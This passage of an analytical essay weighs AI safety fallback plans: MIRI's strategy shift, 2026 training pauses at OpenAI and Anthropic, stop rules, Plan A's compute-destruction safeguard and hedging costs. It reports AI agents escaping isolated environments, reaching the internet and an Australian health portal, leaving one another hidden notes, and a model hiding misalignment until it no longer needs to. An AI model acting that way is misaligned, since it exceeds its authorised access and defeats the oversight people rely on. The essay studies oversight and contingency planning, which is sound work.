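The timing formula limits other exits. One writer estimates, with very low confidence, that emulating human brains on computers so that people could think at the speed of AI might take three to five years, even with very powerful AI and a huge budget. A company whose lead lasts at most a year can't choose this exit when its main plan fails, unless a government secures several more years for it. Using AI to gain a military advantage, and so more time, might be faster but would need much more government support than a Plan C company has.

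### MIRI changes course

At least one organisation has abandoned its main plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, spent most of its first two decades on technical alignment research. In December 2020 its leaders announced that the research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. They had no convincing alternative, and MIRI spent much of the next few years looking for one.

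In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would have to stop the most advanced AI development. The public reaction to AI in 2023 had also made its leaders more hopeful that governments would listen.

MIRI seems to have had no written trigger for changing its plan. Three years passed between its admission that the research had failed and its new strategy. That looks slow, but the evidence formula partly justifies the delay. By 2020 MIRI thought its main plan was very likely to fail, but switching to advocacy would have averted little if nobody was listening. The switch became more valuable once governments were more interested. MIRI also had no product to withdraw and no shareholders to answer to, so admitting failure was easier for it than it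 would be for an AI company.

### The pauses of 2026

Each AI company that paused some work in 2026 fixed a problem and then resumed its previous course, apart from a few projects left on hold. None of these pauses was a change of strategy like MIRI's, but they are the best evidence so far of how quickly companies notice trouble and act on it.

| What OpenAI stopped | What set it off | How long | What restarted it | Was there a written trigger? |
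|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Tighter isolation and wider monitoring | Only for Astra |
| Astra work that fell short of its new security standard | A possible Critical rating, 7 August | Varied by workload | Moving each workload to a more secure environment | Yes |
| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot, 20 September | 11 days | Repairs, and tests in which AI agents tried to break out | For stopping one run, but not for the wider pause |
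| The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worrying results in internal tests | Still on hold in mid-November | Nothing yet | None that OpenAI has pointed to |

The August pause had two causes. One was covered by OpenAI's written rule for Astra, but the other, the hack, was an emergency for which the company had published no trigger. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on hold after the two weeks ended. Its later post *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the run's restart date.

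The cause of the September pause was clearer because OpenAI had written down its assumptions in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent's contact with the chatbot revealed a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused similar work on its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further.

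This is a useful model for planners. Dickens's list of conditions for Google's plan would work the same way if Google committed to reviewing the plan whenever one of the conditions turned out to be false. A written assumption is much easier to use as a trigger than a general feeling that things are going badly.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. During the pause, agents testing its defences escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, according to a company post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents found. It also decided never to resume training the model involved in the September incident.

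News reports differ on what prompted the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, and calls it the second in three months. Both explanations may be partly right, since OpenAI was reviewing many incidents at the time.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company holding back a model before release. In late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited it as a model being held back to meet the company's safety standards. Competitors' releases will make this delay more expensive each month, so it tests OpenAI's resolve more than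 an 11-day pause.

OpenAI has also halted a limited internal rollout because, as IT Brief reports, the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions when earlier models would have stopped. Before restoring limited access, the company wrote new tests based on those failures. Requiring the model to pass such tests is a good restart condition because they check for the behaviour that caused the halt.

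Anthropic's pauses had a similar origin. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its old commitment to pause can't have been the trigger, because Anthropic had rolled it back six months earlier.

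### How fast the companies noticed and decided

OpenAI's August rule on alerts is unusually precise. If the company's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, its safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September the monitoring flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But an automatic stop failed, and staff were confused about whether they should stop the run themselves. They took about two and a half hours to decide what to do and stop it, five times as long as the August rule would allow for a top-priority alert.

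In other cases OpenAI was slow to notice. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out on 11 August, 54 days later. A capability that doubles every four months grows by more than a third in that time. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, so the government lost another 30 days in which it could have responded.

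Forlini reports that before the Hugging Face attack, agents had also been leaving one another notes on a message board for months without the company knowing. A trigger based on agents secretly cooperating would not have gone off during that time.

### Why people explain warnings away

**The evidence is ambiguous.** Mediafax reports that OpenAI's reviewers sometimes took an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it had not got out. That explanation was plausible and reassuring, but the agent had sent requests to outside services.

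Reassuring explanations do more damage when people judge each warning separately. Suppose a plan has a 3% chance of failing, and each of three independent warning signs is three times as likely to appear if the plan is failing. The chance of failure rises to 8% after one sign, 22% after two and 46% after three. A committee that explains away each sign and returns to 3% before looking at the next will never get above 8%, so it will never reach a 10% threshold. The simplest protection is for somebody to list all the earlier warnings before each meeting, including those the committee dismissed, so that the committee judges them together.

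**People count what they have already spent.** A company that has spent a billion dollars on a training run will be reluctant to abandon it, but the money is gone either way. Only future costs and benefits belong in the evidence formula. These include the expected revenue from the finished model, so the run may still be worth completing. But "we can't waste a billion dollars" is easy to confuse with "this model will earn a billion dollars", particularly for the person who approved the spending.

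**Decision-makers often benefit from continuing.** A company bears nearly all the cost of stopping but suffers only part of the harm that stopping prevents. In the earlier example, switching costs 5 and averts a loss of 50. If the company bears the whole cost but only a tenth of the loss, its threshold is 5/5, or 100%, so stopping serves its interests only if failure is certain. For everyone together, the threshold is 10%. Even honest, careful leaders can demand far too much evidence, because they see their own costs most clearly.

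Governments have related problems. The AI Futures Project worries that regulators will approve an unsafe system, partly because officials may defer too much to the companies or want their own policy to succeed.

People can also change the rule itself. In May 2025 Anthropic loosened a security requirement for ASL-3, the set of safeguards it applies to models that could help people build dangerous weapons. It no longer had to guard against theft of a model's weights by employees who already had some access to the systems that process them. About a week later, it announced that the ASL-3 protections were in place. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt objected that weakening a requirement at the last minute defeats the purpose of a safety policy. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt was unsure because outsiders did not know how many employees it covered.

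### Taking the decision away from interested people

**Outside deciders** have less to lose from a pause. OpenAI tried a weaker version of outside decision-making between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, each sent a researcher into the company. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

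But the evaluators had no power to stop anything. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI got a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

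Outsiders would be too slow to make a decision within 30 minutes, and companies worry that they might take secrets to competitors. Outsiders are better suited to deciding when work can restart, which is rarely as urgent. In September OpenAI published sensible conditions for restarting, then decided itself that it had met them. An outside reviewer could have made that judgement without delaying the original stop.

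Written criteria make it harder to explain a warning away, because critics can compare what a company does with what it said it would do. But a company can rewrite them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework in August, just after the Critical threshold had come into play. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since the July attack had exposed dangers that the framework didn't cover well, and the company said it wanted to extend the framework to all of training. A company could show good faith by letting stricter rules take effect immediately and delaying looser ones by six months. That would let it correct a bad rule without immediately excusing a model that had just broken it.

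Precise criteria can also miss risks their writers didn't think of. A threshold for cyber skill would not catch a moderately skilled model that was unusually persistent. A catch-all helps, such as a review after any incident in which an AI system affects computers outside the company.

Under a **default-stop rule**, work stops unless somebody gives a good reason to continue, so uncertainty leads to a pause. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is an example. Its November policy has a similar rule for whole models, which need a safety review before they can move from research to internal use and then to release. But people or software still have to carry out the rule, and on 20 September both hesitated or failed. If most stops turn out to be unnecessary, staff will also be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive, even when its sensitivity is right according to the evidence formula.

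A default stop is harder to apply to a whole strategy because there is no single run to switch off. The nearest equivalent is an expiry date. A company that intends to have its AI solve alignment could announce that this plan ends on 1 January 2028 unless an outside panel agrees that the research has met stated milestones. Without that agreement, the company would stop training stronger models and publicly ask governments for a halt. The date should leave governments the months they would need to respond. The company's leaders might still replace the panel or extend the deadline, but they would have to do so publicly and explain why.

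## How much is lost when a plan breaks

A company can miss the trigger it set for itself, and a government can order a shutdown too late. How much is lost then depends on how the plan fails.

*Graceful degradation* means that a partly broken system still delivers part of its benefit. People can still climb an escalator that has stopped, but a lift that stops can trap them inside. Computer engineers used the term for machines that slow down instead of crashing when a part fails. It is now common in resilience engineering, the study of how systems such as hospitals and power grids cope with events they weren't designed for.

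A *cliff edge* is a point where a small further failure causes a sudden large loss. In nuclear safety standards, the term means a small change in conditions that causes severely abnormal behaviour in a power station, and designers have to leave a margin before any such point. Suppose a station keeps its backup generators in a basement behind a ten-metre sea wall. A 9.9-metre wave does little damage, but a slightly taller one floods the generators, and the reactors overheat without power for cooling. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded the backup generators of a power station that had just withstood a huge earthquake.

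Two plans with the same odds of success can differ a lot in this respect. If a plan succeeds with probability p and scores S when it succeeds and F when it fails, its average score is:

p × S + (1 − p) × F

Suppose two plans each have a 60% chance of success and score 90 if they succeed. If they fail, the first scores 40 and the second scores 5. Their expected scores are 70 and 56. The second plan would need about a 76% chance of success to match the first.

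F also has to be compared with the outcome without any plan. If carrying on as now would score 30, people lose nothing by trying the first plan, because they would score above 30 even if it failed. The second plan could leave them 25 points worse off.

By Kokotajlo's account, *AI 2040*'s Plan A belongs in the first group, because a collapsed deal would be no worse than never having had one. In comments quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ryan Greenblatt also says the plan is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, because verification and strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest. That covers governments carrying out only part of the plan, or doing it badly, but not the harder case of a deal that works for years and then ends.

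### Dry tinder

Plan A is supposed to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves the next AI systems and progress becomes extremely fast. From about 2030, governments hold back software progress (better algorithms and training methods) but keep building data centres. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to help people study the fire, which will spread much faster than before if it gets in.

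His calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates:

1. From 2030 to 2033, the world's computing power for AI grows about fivefold each year. Three years of this multiply it by 125, which Davidson rounds to 100.
2. It grows fivefold for one more year, then by about 60% a year until 2040. Together these multiply it by about 80, which he also rounds to 100. By 2040 the world therefore has about 10,000 times the computing power of 2030.
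3. Each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.
4. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. In 2040 it would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, or roughly 600.

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. The 2040 figure is very sensitive to the inputs. The project actually gives a range for growth after 2034, and the two ends of that range produce speed-ups of about 240 and 1,600. The third step matters even more:

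| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in computing power | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 weeks |

A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that computing power can't speed up everything. If researchers need a week to find out whether an experiment worked, extra chips won't give them the result sooner. To compress a year of progress into a day, an AI would have to find a way around nearly every such delay.

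This is a good objection to the 14-hour figure but a weaker one to the general worry. If a tenth of the year's work can't go any faster, the explosion would take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. The seven extra years of building would make little difference, but the explosion would still be seven to ten times faster than in 2030. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a similar estimate, saying that countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

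Banned algorithms also accumulate under Plan A. Companies publish their new algorithms, and the governments decide which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once.

The number of projects able to start a fast explosion also grows as more companies and countries acquire the chips and the know-how. Suppose each project has a 1% chance per year of trying it in secret. The chance that at least one tries is then 2% a year with two projects and 18% with 20. Each government would also know that a rival could have superintelligence within weeks, which is a reason to move first. The buildup of chips and know-how therefore makes a breakdown more likely as well as more dangerous.

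### Destroying the chips

Davidson raised all this with the AI Futures Project before it published the scenario, and the plan includes a safeguard, *mutually assured compute destruction*. Each side must be able to destroy the data centres that the other builds under the deal. Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this and recommends using both:

- **Codes.** The new American chips work only while they keep receiving a code from China, and the new Chinese chips need one from the US. Either side can switch off the other's chips by going silent.
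- **Location.** The US builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, China would move to seize the American ones, and their staff would presumably wreck the chips before that happened. The US would do the same in Canada.

Codes would be quick and bloodless, but a government might worry that the other side had found a way round them. Buildings in Mongolia are much harder to fake than codes, and attacking them is less dangerous than attacking buildings at home. Kokotajlo fears that Chinese missiles hitting data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war. He isn't committed to the two host countries and thinks several others would accept the role for money and influence.

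If the safeguard works, the two sides go back to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. But China would have caught up on algorithms, since everyone publishes them, and probably on chip design. Davidson worries that a collapse could end with China dominant and a single dictator ruling the world, although he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of this outcome.

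He also has three doubts about whether the safeguard would work.

If a government took several days to detect cheating, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it was only half finished, the cheater could copy its best model and its research elsewhere before losing the data centres. Davidson thinks reliable detection would be very difficult against an opponent with millions of expert-level AI systems looking for holes in the monitoring. He would require AI systems everywhere to refuse that kind of work.

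Kokotajlo's answer is transparency. Monthly inspections would leave a company a month to misbehave, so under Plan A, data centres would publish logs of their research in real time for rival companies and governments to read. This would help a lot against a company that is openly reckless, but less against Davidson's cheat, who tampers with the logs. Reading a log also takes time. In September, OpenAI needed about two and a half hours to stop one suspicious run in its own systems. At the 2040 pace, that would be nearly a fifth of the whole explosion.

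A country planning to cheat could disable the shutdown codes beforehand and send troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. The plan would be harder to carry out with more participants. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the US and others within reach of China. The US could then no longer destroy all of Europe's chips by itself, and Europe and China together might start an intelligence explosion that the US couldn't stop.

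Kokotajlo expects a lot of squabbling over who gets to destroy what, and thinks it could plausibly prevent a good agreement. If it did, the plan would at least fail before anyone had built the new data centres.

Davidson is most concerned about whether a country would be willing to use Plan A's safeguard. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters Washington from attacking Moscow, and the same logic works against the safeguard. If the US started an intelligence explosion, China would know that it would lose its own data centres if it destroyed the American ones, so it might not attack.

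China would also have a particular reason to hesitate. The plan lets countries keep some chips in storage, out of their rivals' reach, in roughly the proportions they had before the deal, with 80% for the US, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. In 2040 the US has 35% of the working chips, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Mutual destruction of the working chips would take China from about half of America's computing power to a tenth of it. That change would look more like an advantage to the US, so the safeguard should deter Beijing from breaking the deal more than it deters Washington.

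Destroying a cheat's chips wouldn't be enough, because it could soon replace them if it kept its chip factories, and could soon rebuild the factories if it kept billions of robots. Plan A therefore puts the factories and robots where the rival can destroy them too. By the late 2030s, destroying them would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia lobbied away American export controls on its chips, and expects vastly more pressure against this arrangement.

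### Would anyone press the button?

When 80,000 Hours put this to Kokotajlo, he agreed that it worried him but said the high cost was intentional. He wants governments to be able to stop a rival that is about to gain total power over them, but not to wreck each other's economies over a tariff. For a lesser danger, he expects ordinary diplomacy. If a Chinese company were developing a risky new way for AI to learn on the job, the US might threaten tariffs or an Olympic snub and leave the data centres alone.

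Kokotajlo described how the button might go unused. In his scenario, a new American president likes AI, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but they think things will probably be fine, so they are unwilling to destroy their own economies by pressing it. The US goes ahead. Kokotajlo considers even this a big improvement on today, because people would have had years to study the technology and criticise the safety arguments. He says the other countries would have acted if the danger were greater.

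That last step leaves out how much a government would lose by acting, which also affects its willingness to act. Under the earlier rule for switching plans, it should act when the chance of disaster exceeds the loss from acting divided by the loss averted. Suppose stopping a rival averts a loss of 80 points. If the government would lose 8 points by destroying the data centres in 2031, it should act once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If AI has become so important by 2040 that the government would lose 40 points, it should wait until the chance passes 50%. The threat gets weaker every year as the economy comes to depend on AI, and the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent gets faster.

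Davidson suggests taking the decision away from people as the number of chips grows. Highly reliable AI systems would destroy the data centres as soon as they detected a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy most of the economy. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year adds up to almost 10% over a decade. The governments would also have to trust AI systems with this decision while, under Plan A, they were still working out whether such systems could be trusted.

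If a deal breaks, either somebody presses the button and destroys the new data centres, causing an enormous economic loss, or nobody does and the world enters the fastest AI race it has ever had. Kokotajlo's claim that a collapse would be no worse than having no deal is plausible early on, while there are few new data centres to destroy, but much less convincing for 2040.

### Stopping everything, or freezing the chips

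Plan S, the complete stop, would avoid building the extra AI data centres. The AI Futures Project expects that, like any long pause, it would lapse and the race would resume, perhaps when relations between the countries were worse. Astral Codex Ten argues that the new race might still be faster than the old one, because chips would have kept improving.

Kokotajlo also objects that Plan S offers less protection against secret projects. Under Plan A, governments can adjust the speed of the legal projects to keep them ahead of any secret one. Under Plan S there are no legal projects to adjust, so a secret project that kept going long enough would eventually take the lead. A stricter version of Plan S would also dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, so that any later race would start slowly. But giving up more chips would also give a bigger advantage to anyone who had hidden some.

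However, a stop that ends early would change fairly little, apart from giving people several years to prepare. Kokotajlo says he might switch to advocating something like Plan S if he became convinced it would be more feasible and more stable. The choice between the plans depends a lot on how long such agreements last.

Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S and sees Plan A as a possible way to get there. He doubts that people and AI systems working together on alignment would reach the right answers, but he can imagine the attempt producing evidence that persuades leaders to stop. They would then have to decide what to do with the computing power already built. Stopping would be much easier in 2031 than in 2038, when hundreds of times as much computing power would be running a large part of the economy.

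Davidson proposes a different order, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, then let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, companies could start building again, but construction takes time, so AI progress would not suddenly speed up.

He sees two main drawbacks. AI that improves by using more computing power is probably safer, because developers can run large models that reason in readable text. Software progress might instead lead to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Better algorithms are also easier to steal than chips. He hopes to limit theft by tightening security and favouring methods that only work at very large scale or on special hardware.

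How much this matters depends on the third step in his calculation. If ten times the computing power makes progress five times faster, the tinder is very dangerous, but secret projects are slow. An explosion that took a year with all the world's chips would take about 19 years with the 1.5% that inspectors might miss. If ten times the computing power only doubles the speed, the tinder is a smaller problem, but the secret project would take only three and a half years. So the assumption that makes Davidson's criticism strongest also makes leaks less of a problem for his alternative.

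Kokotajlo called the proposal "a very reasonable alternative plan" and said he would be very happy with it. He still prefers Plan A, partly because "you can't really uninvent algorithms". People can destroy a data centre, but they couldn't take back software that had made AI dangerously capable. He also suspects that new kinds of AI break safety methods more often than larger versions of the existing kind do. Spare chips would also help with safety. If a safe design needed ten times as much computing power, a world that was still building data centres could supply it within a year or two.

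Both men want a plan that people can reverse, but they have different obstacles in mind. Kokotajlo is thinking about what is physically possible, and Davidson about what people would be willing to do:

| Plan | What has built up when it breaks | The race that follows | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Far more chips, plus banned algorithms | Extremely fast, unless rivals destroy the chips | They can destroy the chips, at a huge cost |
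| Frozen chips, slow software progress | Better algorithms and more capable AI | About the old speed, but starting closer to superintelligence | They can add chips later but can't remove the algorithms |
| Plan S | Cheaper chip-making and the results of any hidden projects | Much like the old race, possibly with worse relations | They can resume AI development whenever they agree to |

Davidson isn't sure that frozen chips are safer, but his argument for starting with them doesn't require certainty. Governments will learn over the next few years whether they can detect cheating, find hidden projects and destroy data centres quickly. If they start with frozen chips and then discover that software progress is too dangerous, they can build more data centres, though this will take a while. If they instead start by building data centres and then discover that the destruction plan doesn't work,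 they will have to persuade people to give up an enormously valuable industry.

This is a strong argument for the early 2030s, when governments would know least. It is weaker if a few years of software progress would produce an algorithm that makes small secret projects dangerous, since that could not be undone. A cautious combination would limit both chips and algorithms at first, then relax whichever limit turned out to be less useful, which is close to starting with a short version of Plan S.

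### Sabotage and a company's lead

The same problem arises without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the strategy of deterrence by sabotage, small failures need not be disastrous. If a covert attack delays a training run by only a month, the attacker can try again or take more drastic action. The strategy also leaves states free to keep their AI industries, so they lose little during a period of successful deterrence.

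But nothing in the strategy limits how many chips states build, so the computing power that could fuel a fast intelligence explosion accumulates without any agreed way to remove it. If a state needs ten weeks to notice a rival's project and prepare an attack, it has time to respond to an intelligence explosion that takes a year, but not to one that takes two weeks. Deterrence could therefore look stable for years and then suddenly stop working, without either side having changed its policy.

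Deterrence could also fail suddenly by leading to war. Plan A proposes building data centres in Canada and Mongolia to avoid attacks on data centres in another country's heartland. The same arrangement would make deterrence safer, but states that trusted each other enough to adopt it could probably sign a broader deal.

A careful company loses its lead gradually. If it is six months ahead and spends four months on safety research without finishing, it still has a two-month lead and can share its results with its rivals. A theft would be more sudden, since a competitor with a stolen copy of the best model could catch up almost overnight.

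The potential loss increases most at the handoff to AI systems. Earlier mistakes cause delays, but after the handoff a misaligned system could stop people from correcting anything. Kokotajlo warns that clever AI systems might hide their misalignment until they no longer need to, so the company may get no warning before it loses control. A gradual handoff, in which people can still take back each task when they hand over the next, would help but would use up more of the company's lead.

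This strategy differs least from what companies are doing anyway, so if it fails, the world is usually only slightly worse off than it would be with no plan. That could still be a terrible outcome, since having no plan may itself lead to one.

### When to accept a cliff edge

Davidson agrees that the extra chips hardly matter to someone who is pessimistic enough. If an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. Someone who expects computing bottlenecks to prevent an explosion, and puts the risk of extinction at 10%, has far more to lose, because the chips could cause an explosion that would not otherwise happen.

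A deal is worth the risk if the chance that it breaks down is below:

(risk with no deal − risk if the deal holds) / (risk if it breaks − risk if it holds)

The risks in this table are illustrative, apart from Davidson's 99% and 10%. They assume that nobody destroys the chips when the deal breaks.

| Risk of catastrophe with no deal | If the deal holds | If it breaks | The deal is worth it if the chance of a breakdown is below |
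|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | 100% | 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 80% | 57% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 11% |

The pessimist should accept almost any agreement, while the optimist needs to be nearly 90% confident that two rival governments will keep it for a decade or more. The history of arms control doesn't justify that much confidence. The two could reasonably disagree about Plan A even if they agreed on exactly how it would fail.

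A large loss when a deal breaks can also be useful, because it deters people from breaking the deal. Suppose a deal with a mild penalty has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, or 65% over ten years. A severe penalty cuts this to 3% a year, or 26% over ten years. If a collapse loses 20 points with the mild penalty and 50 with the severe one, the expected loss is about 13 points either way. The severe penalty helps only if a collapse under it loses less than two and a half times as much as a collapse under the mild one.

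It also works only on people who are deciding whether to cheat. A war over Taiwan could end the deal for other reasons. In the failure that Kokotajlo considers most likely, regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous system while everyone keeps to the deal, so no government would have a reason to press the button.

The governments could limit the loss by adding temporary measures to use before giving up AI permanently. If chips start working again once the code resumes, a government that saw something alarming could withhold its code for two days while inspectors investigated. The other side would do the same, so neither could use this casually to win a trade dispute. But two days without AI does far less harm than losing it for good, so a government could justify it on much weaker evidence. The chips might also be off before the intelligence explosion had got very far.

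## What hedging costs

If a government's fallback is to switch off its chips for two days, it bears the cost only when it uses that fallback. Most hedging costs arise earlier, even if nothing goes wrong.

Planners who hedge may spend money, time or attention, give up the benefits of faster AI, or accept new dangers that the hedge creates. Of these drawbacks, the expense is the easiest to measure and often the smallest.

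**Time.** Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI developers will probably have to pay "safety taxes", much as car makers have to pay for seat belts. A safer training method might need more computing power and so take longer. The delay shrinks a careful company's or country's lead over its rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

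Hedging can divide the attention of a small group of specialists. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues report that barely 50 people in the world work on technology for verifying how AI chips are used, a count they call optimistic. If all 50 worked on one project and a second project needed 20 of them, the first would lose 40% of its staff, and extra funding wouldn't replace them quickly.

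Delaying AI also delays its benefits. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the delay lasts ten years. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that AI might have protected people from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic during that time. As people spend longer on alignment, the danger from AI falls, but the danger from other causes accumulates.

Suppose the risk from building superintelligence is 40% today and halves with every five years of preparation, while other catastrophes add 0.2 percentage points of risk a year. Waiting then stops being worthwhile after about 24 years, or after about 12 if other catastrophes add a full point a year. Alexander also thinks the right delay is decades rather than centuries.

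How much people give up depends on the plan. Under Plan A the economy is still growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33, so people give something up only in comparison with an unrestrained race that goes well. They would give up more under Scher and colleagues' halt, although they could still use existing AI and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Hedging can create new dangers. Some plans make a later race faster by letting data centres multiply, and others give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings. But the computing power needed to train a given AI has been falling about threefold each year. After two and a half years at that rate, one chip could do work that takes 16 today. Their treaty therefore restricts AI research, and inspectors would keep track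 of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. They think the current course would concentrate power more than their treaty would, because it might leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people.

Sarma and colleagues suggest why planners underestimate many of these costs. If a government fails to prepare and disaster follows, everyone can see the failure. If it regulates too early, the harm is spread thinly over research that nobody began and startups that couldn't afford the paperwork, and nobody can count the inventions that would have resulted.

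### The price of robustness

In 2004 the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a way of controlling how much a planner gives up for protection. They called the sacrifice the price of robustness:

price of robustness = (best result if the estimates are right − result of the protected plan) / best result if the estimates are right

In the example with four futures, the mixed plan scored 72, or 10% less, in the future where the company lead scored 80.

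Their problems included choosing the most valuable cargo without knowing exactly what each item weighs. Planners who assume that every item will be as heavy as possible waste a lot of space. Bertsimas and Sim instead let planners choose a number, Γ (gamma), for how many estimates can go wrong at once without breaking the plan. *The price of robustness* (2020), a set of slides on their paper, explains that protection is greatest when Γ covers every uncertain estimate. For a budget, the condition is:

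planned spending + the Γ largest possible overruns ≤ budget

Suppose an agency has $100 million for AI safety projects. Each project costs $10 million but has an independent 10% chance of overrunning to $15 million.

| Overruns the agency allows for (Γ) | Projects it can start | Price of robustness | Chance of staying within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 35% |
| 2 | 9 | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | 8 | 20% | over 99.9% |
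| All | 6 | 40% | 100% |

The first cut adds a lot of safety for a small loss because projects rarely all go wrong together. But suppose the overruns have a common cause, such as a shortage of researchers that has a 10% chance of affecting every project at once. The agency then has a 90% chance of staying within budget whether it starts ten projects, nine or eight. Only the drastic cut to six would help. Many dangers to AI plans also have a common cause, so a modest hedge may add less safety than the first table suggests.

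### The premium for waiting

People can also hedge by putting off a decision they can't undo. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck helped develop the theory of real options, which treats such a decision like a financial option. Someone who acts now gives up the chance to decide later, when they will know more, so the benefits of acting now have to make up for that loss.

Zhao gives an example in a set of university slides. A project costs $84 and will earn either $5 or $15 a year forever, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, investing now is worth $16 on average. Waiting a year to find out which it is, and investing only if it is $15, is worth $30 on average in today's money. So the investor should wait, even though investing now would be profitable on average.

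The general rule is to invest only when:

V ≥ β / (β − 1) × I

Here V is the value of the project and I is its cost. The number β, which is greater than 1, is the solution to:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates each year, r is the interest rate, and δ is the share of the project's value that people lose for each year they wait. Everything above cost is the option premium. More uncertainty raises it, and a higher cost of delay lowers it.

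If the interest rate is 4%, waiting loses 4% of the project's value each year, and the volatility of that value is 20%, the project has to be worth twice its cost to justify investing now. If volatility is 40%, it has to be worth 3.7 times its cost. If volatility is 20% but waiting loses a fifth of the project's value each year, 1.12 times its cost is enough.

Because the handoff to AI systems is hard to undo, a company should want much more than a slightly favourable balance of risks before going ahead. If rivals are catching up, though, δ is high and the company has less reason to wait. The theory gives little support for delaying most preparations, because a government can dismiss inspectors it doesn't need but can't recover the time lost by training them too late.

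### Splitting a budget

A group with a fixed budget has to decide how much of it to take from the main plan. Suppose it gives a share x to the main plan and the rest to a fallback. The main plan works with probability p(x) = 0.6√x. If it fails, the fallback works with probability q(1 − x) = 0.4√(1 − x). The square roots mean that returns diminish, since four times the money only doubles the chance of success. The earlier formula for a plan with a fallback then becomes:

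chance of success = p(x) + (1 − p(x)) × q(1 − x)

If the main plan gets all the resources, the chance of success is 60%. If the fallback gets a tenth of them, the main plan's chance drops to 57%, but the fallback succeeds in about one in eight of the cases where the main plan fails, so the total chance rises to 62%. That split is close to the best possible. An even split gives 59%, which is worse than not hedging.

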